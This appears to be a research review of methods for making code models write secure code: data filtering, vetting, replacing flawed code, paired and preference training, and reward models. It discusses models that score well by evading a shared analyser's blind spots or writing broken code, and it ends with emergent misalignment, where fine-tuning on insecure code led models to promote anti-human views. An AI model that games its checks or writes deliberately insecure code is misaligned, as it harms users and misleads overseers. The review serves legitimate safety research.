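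The filtered fine-tuning data contained no function that triggered Semgrep's rules, so Semgrep would have flagged almost nothing in the second model's output if that output had depended only on the fine-tuning data and matched its frequencies. The most obvious source of the remaining problems is DeepSeek-Coder's pretraining data, which the researchers did not filter. Fine-tuning on the full data hardly changed the number of security problems, perhaps because that data resembled the pretraining code.

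Some descriptions may also have called for insecure code, because they came from real functions and the most common security problem in the training data was unsafe deserialisation. When a description asks the model to load an object from a file in Python's pickle format, the model can hardly comply without triggering the rule, even if the training data has been filtered.

The remaining problems also include mistakes that the model did not copy from its training data. Maintainability problems were far more common in the first model's output than in that data. Yet filtering reduced these problems by 71%, so even mistakes that were uncommon in the data seem to have strongly influenced how often the model made them.

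Semgrep both filtered the data and scored the output, so the 45% may overstate the improvement in security. A model that switched from forms of a flaw that Semgrep detects to forms it misses would score better without being more secure. Scoring the existing output with a second analyser such as CodeQL would help to check for this, as long as it didn't miss the same forms.

An example in the paper shows that some of the measured improvement may not matter for security. When asked to create a hashed column from a vehicle's listing number, the first model used the old hash function MD5 and the second used SHA-256. Semgrep flags MD5 because attackers can make two different inputs with the same hash, but that may be harmless in a column of vehicle listings.

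The evidence on ability is also limited. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so it could miss a loss of several percentage points. On the much larger set of descriptions, both models reproduced the original programmer's function exactly about 11% of the time, and their other answers were equally similar to the originals on average. A large general loss is therefore unlikely, but neither measure shows whether the second model became worse at the tasks where the filter removed the most examples.

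Each result comes from a single training run, and the runs differed slightly in length. The researchers saved five versions of each model during training and kept the one with the lowest loss on separate data, which was the fourth for the full data and the fifth for the filtered data. This difference is unlikely to explain a 2.7-fold drop, but repeated runs would show how much the smaller figures vary.

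### One SQL query

Xia and Alalfi made a similar comparison on a smaller scale, filtering only for security problems. They trained one copy of CodeT5, a small pretrained model, on 113,811 Python functions and another on the same set without the 6,965 functions (6%) that Bandit flagged.

The test had five prompts, each for a task that programmers often do insecurely. On three of them, both models produced useless code. When asked to run a shell command, for instance, one model repeated the same two-line check 54 times and never wrote code to run anything. On a fourth prompt, about loading data from a file, both models used JSON, which is a safe format.

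The remaining prompt was to check whether a user exists in an SQL database. The model trained on all the functions pasted the username into the query, while the other model used placeholders, which is the secure method. Neither query worked as written. The second checked many times that the username matched a placeholder, when one check would have been enough.

This result is consistent with filtering having pushed the insecure share below half, but it comes from only one query. The researchers ran each prompt three times and got identical answers, probably because of a low temperature, so the repeats add no information. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model's probabilities can switch the answer from insecure to secure. Removing a random 6% of the functions might have had the same effect, and the researchers did not train a comparison model to check. They describe their evidence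 as weak.

### Vetted and unvetted instructions

Developers could also vet the smaller datasets they use for instruction tuning. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared two such datasets using Meta's general assistant, Llama 2 7B Chat. One had 2,400 examples of code that a judge model trained for the task had marked as free of vulnerabilities. The other was CodeAlpaca, a public set of 20,000 coding instructions that nobody had vetted for security.

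The table gives the share of answers rated secure on three tests. The first used 54 unfinished programs from the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues, the second used 270 variations on them, and the third was CyberSecEval. The last column gives the share of HumanEval problems solved.

| Added training data | Secure: 54 programs | Secure: 270 variations | Secure: CyberSecEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
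| None | 43% | 59% | 23% | 14.5% |
| 2,400 vetted examples | 63% | 76% | 26% | 16.0% |
| 20,000 unvetted examples | 41% | 50% | 29% | 20.3% |
| Both | 54% | 75% | 30% | 18.8% |

On the first two tests, the vetted data made the model much more secure, while the unvetted data made it slightly less secure. Mou and colleagues conclude that secure, high-quality code improves security without harming ability, and that unvetted code may compromise security.

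The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vetting, because the two datasets also differ in size, source and type of task. The researchers made the vetted examples with the same procedure that produced the 270 variations, so the training data resembled that test. The judge that selected the training code also scored the first two tests. It agreed with human experts on about three quarters of programs, and a model trained on code it approved could learn to write code that the judge approves even when the judge is wrong.

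On CyberSecEval, the only one of the three security tests from outside the project, training on the unvetted data gave slightly better results than training on the vetted data. Vetting may still have helped, but this experiment can't show that it did. A better experiment would train two models from one dataset, one on all the examples and one on only those the judge approved. A different judge could then score both models.

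Training on the vetted code also made the model worse at fixing vulnerable programs. The original Llama model repaired 43% of them, compared with 25% after training on vetted code and 6% after training on unvetted code. Neither dataset was designed to teach repair, so training on a narrow set of new examples may have weakened a skill the model already had.

### Filtering a pretraining corpus

Models learn most of their coding habits in pretraining, which the experiments above did not change. The closest test at that stage filtered out code with syntax errors rather than security flaws. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1 8B, which was already pretrained, and continued its pretraining on another 50 billion tokens, about 16% of them code. They repeated this with different versions of the Python files from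 The Stack v2 and kept everything else the same.

One filter removed every file that Python could not compile, 9.7% of the total. A second removed 34% of the remaining files because they scored low on the code analyser Pylint or had overly long comments. The table shows the results after all 50 billion tokens of training. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval but has more tests for each.

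| Python files used | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Only files that compile | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Files that also score well on Pylint | 39.5% | 33.2% |

The paper says that removing files with syntax errors improved both scores, and He and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that this filter improves correctness. But the gain on HumanEval was fewer than two problems out of 164, and the HumanEval+ score ended slightly lower. The unfiltered model's HumanEval score rose by 2.6 points between two checkpoints during training, so a one-point difference is probably noise.

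The experiment is more useful as evidence on whether filtering harms performance. The two filters together deleted about 40% of the Python files without lowering either score. One reason is that each version of the model trained on the same number of tokens, too few for a full pass through the files, so other files took the place of the deleted ones. A developer with plenty of data could probably use a strict security filter without harming performance on common tasks, though examples of rare tasks might run out.

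Filters can also do harm. CleanTest, a filter for Java unit tests described by He and colleagues, improved most overall results and shortened fine-tuning, but one model, StarCoder, then produced fewer tests that compiled.

None of these experiments removed insecure code from a pretraining corpus and then measured how often the model wrote it. Fujii and colleagues tested ten abilities, including arithmetic and reading comprehension, but not security. The developers of The Stack v2 screened it for malware, personal information and unsuitable licences but, as He and colleagues point out, did not test how each filter affected the finished model. So it is unclear whether filtering pretraining data would achieve a larger reduction than the 45% that Improta and colleagues measured after fine-tuning. It could, because the model would not already have learned the flaws, but later training on unfiltered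 code could reintroduce them.

None of them gave flawed code a lower weight, either. Researchers could adapt the design of *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) to do so. In each of its training runs, 70% of the tokens come from a fixed collection of Python code. The other 30% come from three sources whose proportions vary between runs, so raising the share of one lowers the combined share of the other two. Its main target is problems like those in HumanEval. If the varying sources were insecure and secure versions of the same tasks, the runs would show directly how the share of flawed code affects the output.

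### Replacing flawed code

Replacing a flawed example with a sound one lowers prevalence more than deleting it does. Replacing a share *s* of the flawed examples lowers prevalence from *p* to (1 − *s*)*p*. If 70% of the 6,000 joined queries are replaced, 1,800 remain out of 10,000 examples, or 18%. If the same queries are deleted, and no sound examples are deleted by mistake, 1,800 remain out of 5,800, or 31%. Replacement also keeps the names, structure and purpose of the original code, so the model loses little of what else it would have learned from it.

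Jahanshahi and Mockus propose using version histories to find replacements for flawed code. Their method looks up each file in the archive World of Code and, if a later version exists, puts that in the corpus instead. Because the archive covers nearly all public projects, a file fixed in one project can replace the same vulnerable file in another whose owner never updated it. They estimate that 101 million files in the full Stack v2 have a newer version. Half of the updates they found dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before the corpus came out.

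They suggest using all newer versions, since it isn't always clear from a commit message that a change fixed something. An update can introduce new bugs, but most don't, and developers could repeat the process as further fixes appear. If the corpus already contains the newer version, replacing the old file creates a duplicate, and deleting the old file would work just as well.

The main limitation is that most flawed code has no fix to copy. More than half of the files in The Stack v2 are first versions that nobody changed, and very few have a later version that fixes a known CVE. If programmers had fixed 5% of the joined queries in a corpus, using those fixes would lower the insecure share only from 60% to 57%. The method works better for vulnerabilities in widely copied libraries than for everyday idioms in abandoned projects. Jahanshahi and Mockus did not train a model on the updated files.

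Where flawed code has no corrected version, a language model could write one. Fujii and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the files that had passed their filters, first to improve the style and then to make each program self-contained and efficient. Rewriting for style alone raised the HumanEval score from 39.5% to 48.6%, a far larger gain than any filter produced, and the second step added another 5 or 6 points.

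However, the rewriting instructions required descriptive names, useful comments and code free of errors, but did not mention security. An insecure query built by joining strings can meet all of those requirements. The rewritten corpus may therefore contain many of the old flaws, as well as any that the rewriting model introduced.

Rewriting can also change names that other code depends on. The rewriting model gave functions names in Python's standard style, and models trained on the result scored about 10 points lower on MBPP, a test that calls functions by non-standard names. The researchers attributed the drop to the mismatched names and stopped using the test. In real projects, renaming a function can break code that still calls it by its old name.

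A security version of this method would ask a model to fix only the functions that an analyser flags. Mou and colleagues provide a rough idea of how well that might work. They gave 20 models 477 vulnerable programs and told them which weakness to remove from each. The best model, Claude 3 Sonnet, fixed 66% of them according to a judge model, and newer models would probably do better.

If a model fixed 66% of the joined queries that the analyser in the first example caught, and rewrote the false alarms without making them insecure, the insecure share would fall from 60% to 32%. That is only slightly lower than the 36% from deletion, but rewriting would keep all 10,000 queries instead of 5,000. A perfect rewriter would lower the share to 18%, because only the joined queries that the analyser missed would remain.

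## Training on counterexamples and labelled flaws

Pairing a flawed function with a counterexample, the secure version of the same function, can show a model which part was wrong, which deleting the flawed function cannot do. The two versions of `find_user` first differ where one has a quote mark and the other has a question mark, so the pair isolates the choice that makes the function insecure. The model also still sees the flaw, which may help it recognise the same flaw in a user's code.

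A developer can't simply add both versions to the training data, because a model that matches frequencies would then write the flaw half the time. The flawed version needs a different loss. Suppose the model gives the insecure token a probability *q* and the secure token the rest. Ordinary training on the secure version has a loss of −log(1 − *q*). An "unlikelihood" loss on the flawed version penalises the probability of the insecure token, and it also equals −log(1 − *q*). The total is

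$$L(q) = -2\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at *q* = 0. Ordinary training on a mixed corpus has its lowest loss at the flaw's share of the data instead.

With only two options, the penalty doubles the effect of training on the secure version. With several, it does more, because training on the placeholder lowers the probability of every alternative, while the penalty specifically lowers that of the flawed one.

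### Secure and insecure prefixes

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, an early method of this kind. SVEN leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a prefix, a short series of learned numbers that the model processes as if they came from earlier text. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and another towards insecure code. The training data came from 803 security fixes on GitHub, each with the function before and after the fix, and covered nine kinds of weakness in Python, C and C++.

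Training combines three losses:

- On the tokens that the fix changed, the ordinary loss teaches each prefix to predict its own version of the code.
- On the same tokens, a contrastive loss compares the probability under the matching prefix with the probability under the opposite one:

$$-\log\frac{P_{\text{matching}}}{P_{\text{matching}} + P_{\text{opposite}}}.$$

- On the unchanged tokens, another loss penalises differences between the model's predictions with and without the prefix, to preserve its general coding ability.

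In a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%. With the secure prefix, pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 14.0% to 11.7%, or about four of the 164 problems. Pass@1 changed less in two other models, rising from 15.7% to 16.8% in InCoder and falling from 13.8% to 13.2% in SantaCoder.

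The results also fit the earlier argument about temperature. The original model's overall security rate hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.8, but at 0.1 its code for a given task tended to be either always secure or always insecure. With the secure prefix, the model wrote secure code more often at lower temperatures, as one would expect if the prefix had made the secure version the most likely one on most tasks.

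In one SQL task, every valid answer the model wrote with the prefix was secure, even when the prompt began with a function that ran an SQL command insecurely. This was an easy case, though, because SQL injection made up a quarter of the training pairs.

### Why the pairs need checking

He and Vechev took their pairs from three existing collections and inspected the commits by hand. One collection labelled a commit as a path traversal fix because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix", but the commit only changed a directory name. Other commits fixed a real flaw but also reorganised unrelated code.

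To test whether the checking mattered, the researchers trained another version on all 15,207 pairs of functions changed in those commits, about 19 times as many as the 803 checked pairs. This version did worse on both security and HumanEval than the one trained on the checked pairs.

Bad labels probably do more harm in paired training than in ordinary training. A mislabelled function is still an example of working code, but in paired training the model learns from the difference between two versions of the same code. If the only difference is a new directory name, the model learns to associate that name with security. The comparison covered only one model, and He and Vechev reused the training settings from the smaller dataset, which may not have suited the larger one.

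### Raising secure tokens and lowering insecure ones

SVEN's developers and two colleagues then applied the unlikelihood loss to instruction tuning. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, call the method SafeCoder. In one of their pairs, a function creates an RSA encryption key with 2,048 bits in the secure version and 1,024 in the insecure one. The loss for a pair covers only the tokens that differ:

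$$L = -\sum_{\text{secure}}\log P(x_t) \;-\; \sum_{\text{insecure}}\log\bigl(1-P(x_t)\bigr).$$

The same training run also includes ordinary instructions and answers, with the usual loss, so that the model learns to be useful as well as secure.

An automated search of 145 million commits supplied more pairs. A keyword filter reduced the commits to 150,000. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 of the projects, and the researchers kept a fix only if CodeQL found a flaw before it and none after it. That left 1,211 fixes, which balancing and cleaning reduced to 465. Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the total to 1,268.

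The table compares models after the same instruction tuning with and without the pairs.

| Model | Secure code, without pairs | Secure code, with pairs | HumanEval, without pairs | HumanEval, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder 3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
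| Llama 2 7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

All six models scored slightly lower on HumanEval, so the loss of ability is probably real, though the researchers describe it as negligible. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, one model's score fell by 2.7 points, another's rose by 5.6, and the rest hardly changed.

A further experiment removed the unlikelihood loss to measure how much the flawed halves of the pairs contributed. StarCoder 1B reached 87.0% instead of 92.1%, so the secure halves alone accounted for most of its improvement. Phi-2 reached 79.0% instead of 90.9%, so more than half of its improvement depended on the flawed halves. Training on whole programs instead of only the differing tokens also lowered both models' scores by more than 10 percentage points.

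### Preference training on pairs

Preference training can use the same pairs, with the secure version as the better answer. It rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between the two versions. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) tested two common versions, DPO and SimPO, and a new one called localized preference optimization (LPO). LPO first calculates

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{n_{\text{sec}}}\sum_{\text{secure}}\log P(x_t) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{n_{\text{ins}}}\sum_{\text{insecure}}\log P(x_t),$$

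where the sums cover only the differing tokens, each *n* is the length of the whole answer and *β* sets the strength of the effect. The loss is −log σ(Δ − γ), where σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as Δ grows, and the constant γ sets how large a gap training aims for. An ordinary loss on the rest of the secure program helps to preserve coding ability.

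The researchers had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of secure and flawed Python programs, with explanations of the flaws. Before preference training, they fine-tuned each model on the explanations and the secure programs. The table shows the share of programs with at least one security problem on the SecurityEval test, and pass@1 on the Python part of HumanEval-X.

| Training | StarCoder2 7B, insecure | StarCoder2 7B, pass@1 | Mistral 7B, insecure | Mistral 7B, pass@1 |
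|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% | 54.6% | 27.4% |
| Secure programs only | 31.6% | 38.2% | 27.4% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% | 27.6% | 36.5% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% | 14.7% | 28.7% |

DPO and SimPO added almost nothing to fine-tuning on the secure programs. Pairing secure and flawed versions of a program therefore seems to help only if the loss concentrates on the code that differs. One reason may be that the DPO and SimPO losses also depend on the code after the change, which the model predicts from different preceding text in each version.

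After LPO, StarCoder2 kept the ability it had gained from fine-tuning, while Mistral lost most of its improvement. In manual checks, the researchers found that the models sometimes added needless complexity, such as extra error handling, for the sake of security.

Label quality mattered here too. Analysers flagged 37.4% of GPT-4o's supposedly secure programs, and asking GPT-4o to fix them lowered the share to 12.7%. StarCoder2 wrote insecure code in 30.7% of cases after LPO on the original set and in 11.4% after LPO on the corrected set. Removing the remaining flagged pairs made no difference to security, so a moderate number of bad labels may be tolerable.

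### Weaknesses missing from the pairs

The evidence is mixed on whether training pairs about one weakness, such as SQL injection, also teach a model to avoid others. SVEN raised the share of generated code that was secure from 53.4% to 77.1% on four kinds of weakness absent from its training data, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another 13. On unseen weaknesses, SafeCoder raised Mistral's share from 57.7% to 67.4%, but had little effect on CodeLlama and Phi-2 and lowered StarCoder 1B's share by 4 percentage points.

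LPO appeared to generalise better. The researchers removed every pair whose category of weakness appeared in either of two tests, then trained StarCoder2 again. The retrained model wrote insecure code in 16.6% of SecurityEval cases, compared with 11.4% after training on all the pairs and 56.3% before any of this training. But the full set covered 431 categories of weakness, many of which overlap. A model that has never seen pairs labelled as SQL injection may still have learned from other pairs to keep user input separate from commands.

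Teaching a model safer coding patterns may also not be enough to prevent some flaws. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained learned prompts and prefixes on 140,668 pieces of Python that had passed three analysers, with no flawed counterparts. The best methods cut injection into SQL and system commands by 92%, but were less effective against path traversal and hard-coded passwords, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the need to reason about context. A placeholder is nearly always right for a SQL query, but opening a file safely depends on which folders the user may read.

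### Judges with the same blind spots

SafeCoder used CodeQL both to select its new training pairs and to score the model's output. Every new pair therefore contained a flaw that CodeQL could detect and a fix that removed the warning. As with filtering, the model could keep writing forms of a flaw that CodeQL misses without lowering its score.

According to *SPLASH* (2026), analysers are good at finding dangerous code, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Missing checks may be among the flaws that models are most likely to learn from public code, so a set of pairs chosen by an analyser could contain too few examples of a very common flaw.

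SafeCoder did less well under a broader test. Its own evaluation checked each task for one particular weakness, and the tasks covered every combination of weakness and language in the new training pairs. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* instead counted any problem that CodeQL or Bandit found. On SecurityEval, SafeCoder models still wrote insecure programs about half the time, only 4 to 7 percentage points less often than the original models. On LLMSecEval, three of the four SafeCoder models did worse than the originals. LPO had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had used the same two analysers to correct their training data.

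Using more analysers catches more vulnerabilities, but still misses some. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found that CodeQL can miss over 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026), more than one in eight Python samples that passed both Bandit and Semgrep had a vulnerability that the researchers could trigger by running the code. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) treats a CodeQL score as a proxy for security and adds a test that also uses SonarQube.

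### Secure code that does not work

A security analyser would count an empty function as secure because it contains no flaws. Dai and colleagues give an example in which a model had to write a program that creates files containing random numbers. The original model's program worked but had a path traversal flaw. After the researchers applied CodeGuard+, a method that favours secure tokens during generation, the model wrote only import statements and the first line of the function.

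Paired training can also make a model's code less often insecure but less likely to work. Removing LPO's ordinary loss on unchanged code lowered StarCoder2's insecure share further, from 11.4% to 8.0%, but also lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 27.4%. The LPO paper reports that models trained this way tended to write incoherent code that analysers could mistake for secure code.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested SVEN, SafeCoder and a method that rewrites prompts, and found that 37% to 60% of the supposedly secure programs did not work. Security training may not be the cause, because small models write a lot of broken code anyway. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model solved only 14% of HumanEval problems before He and Vechev added a SVEN prefix.

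*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the original model with SafeCoder, *ProSec* (2024) and the paper's own method, SecCoderX. ProSec induces a model to write flawed code, then uses preference training to correct the flaws. The last column of the table averages scores from two security tests, which give each secure answer credit for how well it works and each insecure answer zero.

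| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | HumanEval+ | Secure, CyberSecEval | Secure, CWEval | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 61.5% | 33.6% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 62.1% | 67.9% | 19.5% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 59.5% | 69.3% | 27.4% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 82.7% | 69.4% | 38.7% | 35.8% |

SafeCoder and ProSec raised the model's security score on CyberSecEval but lowered it on CWEval. Nearly all of the original model's secure answers on CWEval also worked, which suggests that broken programs seldom pass its security tests. These older methods may therefore have lowered the CWEval score by making the model write more programs that don't work.

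The comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeCoder. Its developers designed it for models that had not yet had instruction tuning and warned that it did not cover models that had. Wu and colleagues applied it to an already well-tuned model, so some of the damage may have come from the ordinary instructions that accompany the pairs. On CodeLlama, a weaker model, SafeCoder raised the HumanEval+ score from 26.0% to 34.9%. ProSec's developers designed it for fully trained models, so this doesn't explain its losses.

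### Rewards for the model's own code

SecCoderX uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a judge scores them. The judge is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on labelled vulnerabilities, many of which came from security fixes. It receives the code and the kind of weakness to look for. A secure answer earns a larger reward if its length and structure resemble the model's original answer, so the model earns less for writing an empty function.

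SecCoderX improved both security and the HumanEval+ score in the test on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Wu and colleagues describe the gain in working and secure code as about 10%, but that figure is relative, and the share of such code rose by 3.4 percentage points for this model. Across four test sets, the judge caught 81% of flaws on average, but only 59% of its warnings were correct.

Other methods from 2026 reward smaller units of code. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, compare flawed functions with their fixes and label each block of code as vulnerable if the fix changed it. They use these labels to train a scoring model that rates a program block by block as another model writes it. The software can then keep the highest-scoring of several continuations without retraining the model that writes the code. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) rewards individual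 tokens. Its rewards depend on a teacher model, so how well the teacher handles security limits what the student model can learn.

### Labelling flaws during pretraining

Most flawed code has no matching fix, but a developer could still label it. An analyser would scan the pretraining corpus, and a script would put a "clean" or "flagged" marker in front of each function. The model would train on the whole corpus with the ordinary loss. After training, the software running the model would put the clean marker in front of every request.

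The marker becomes part of the context, so the model should learn a separate share of insecure code for each marker. The analyser in the filtering example would flag half of the 10,000 queries and mark the other half as clean. Of the flagged queries, 84% are joined, compared with 36% of the clean ones. Given the clean marker, a model that matches frequencies would therefore write joined queries 36% of the time, the same share as after filtering.

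Labelling has no advantage in the flaw rate, but it keeps the 5,000 flagged queries, which can still teach the model about databases and what flawed code looks like. However, anyone who can insert the flagged marker could get joined queries in 84% of answers, and the flaw rate will stay near 60% if the model makes little use of the markers.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this kind of labelling with languages. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In another run, they put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only. When they tested that model without the instruction, it reliably answered in French. Frequency matching predicts this, because all the training examples without the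 instruction were in French.

Labels do not always work so well. He and Vechev fine-tuned a model on code that began with a comment stating whether it was secure or vulnerable. The comments gave no control over whether the model wrote secure code, and the training ruined its ability to write working code. Their dataset was tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so labels might work better at that scale.

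### Could flawed code make correction easier?

Keeping flawed code in pretraining might even help later training to suppress it. The gradient of the unlikelihood loss with respect to the logits is proportional to *q*, the probability of the insecure token. If filtering has already made a flaw rare in ordinary contexts, training on the pairs will barely affect it, and the flaw could still appear in unusual contexts, such as a project full of old code. A model trained on many examples of a flaw may also have a clearer internal representation of it, which later training could use.

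SVEN's results are consistent with this idea. Its prefixes had about 0.1% as many parameters as the model and were trained on a few hundred pairs, yet they changed the security rate by over 30 points. The model had therefore probably already learned both secure and insecure idioms. Wu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from SecCoderX. But none of these researchers compared their model with one pretrained on cleaner code, which might have needed less correction. A proper test would be to pretrain two models, one with the flawed code and one without it, and then train both on the same pairs.

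### Insecure code and behaviour far from code

Training on flawed code can also affect a model's behaviour outside programming. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure code became more likely to promote anti-human views in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect and did not find it after training on similar code without the flaws.

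Tan and colleagues then tried to prevent emergent misalignment with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour before each training example and removes it after training. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment. So did an instruction describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors, but a similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the flawed answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less.

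However, the models inoculated against malice still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. Tan and colleagues think this may be because the instruction described malice, not the flaw. In another experiment, they trained a model on answers in capitalised Spanish, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but often kept the capitals. An instruction that names the coding flaw might therefore stop a model from adopting it. Testing this would require measuring how often the model then writes the flaw.

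Emergent misalignment is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining, where flawed code appears among secure code and most of the flaws are accidental. Context also seems to matter, since Betley and colleagues found less misalignment when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. The risk is greater for a developer who adds flawed programs to instruction-tuning data, because the model learns to give them if the dataset presents them as ordinary answers. SafeCoder avoids this by training the model to make flawed programs less likely, and SVEN by confining them to a separate prefix that users can discard.
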